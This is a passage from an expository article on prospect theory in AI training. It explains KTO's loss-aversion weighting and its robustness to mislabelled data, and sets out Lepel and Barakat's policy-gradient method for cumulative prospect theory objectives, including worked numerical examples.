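The reference point and the S-shape both improved the results. Setting λD to 0.5 makes undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the usual estimates of human loss aversion. This hurt performance on both tests but slightly improved it on a third, which covered programming. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most tests reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that a higher weight on undesirable responses may suit tasks such as preventing abusive text. They therefore choose λ to suit the task, and its value isn't an estimate of how the people who labelled the responses feel about losses.

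In other experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One explanation from Ethayarajh and colleagues is that the curve is flat at both ends, so responses with extreme rewards have almost no effect on training, and mislabelled examples therefore tend to have little influence. This would help even if no human were loss-averse. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, partly because of another practical advantage, which is that KTO copes with unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

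Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that preferences between responses do not reveal the values that prospect theory assigns to them. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 in one case, and 5 and 4 in another. Under the standard model, preferences depend only on the difference in reward, so people prefer the first response 73% of the time in both cases, and even unlimited comparisons could not distinguish them. But if the reference point is fixed at 2, both responses are losses in the first case and gains in the second.

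### Maximising a CPT objective over time

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to maximise the CPT value of its total reward. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, scores each episode, and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The score is usually the total reward. Lepel and Barakat derive the score for CPT, which applies v to the total and also depends on how likely the policy is to produce better or worse totals. Without probability weighting, the score is v of the total reward.

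The algorithm provably converges to policies that, to a first approximation, no small change would improve, though these may not be the best policies overall. The data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of policy parameters, more slowly than for earlier methods that estimate the gradient using only values of the objective.

They also show that the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the person at the stall can take an even chance of winning or losing 100. If v is linear and λ is 1, so that only probability weighting affects the result, the 1992 weights give always taking the bet a CPT value of −3.3 and never taking it a value of 0. Taking it with a probability of 10% has a value of +2.0, because the 5% chance of winning then has a weight of 0.132 and the 5% chance of losing has a weight of only 0.111. An assistant that maximised CPT value would therefore decide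 by a random draw. If the draw selected the bet, its value would again be −3.3, and the person would want to back out.

A person with these weights might choose this way without thinking it wise, so an assistant that imitated the pattern perfectly could still advise them poorly. Lepel and Barakat assume that v and the weighting functions are known, for example from surveys or experts, and leave inferring them to future work. Their algorithm could maximise the objective equally well with a λ of 1 or 2.25, so its success wouldn't indicate which value the person would want an assistant to use.
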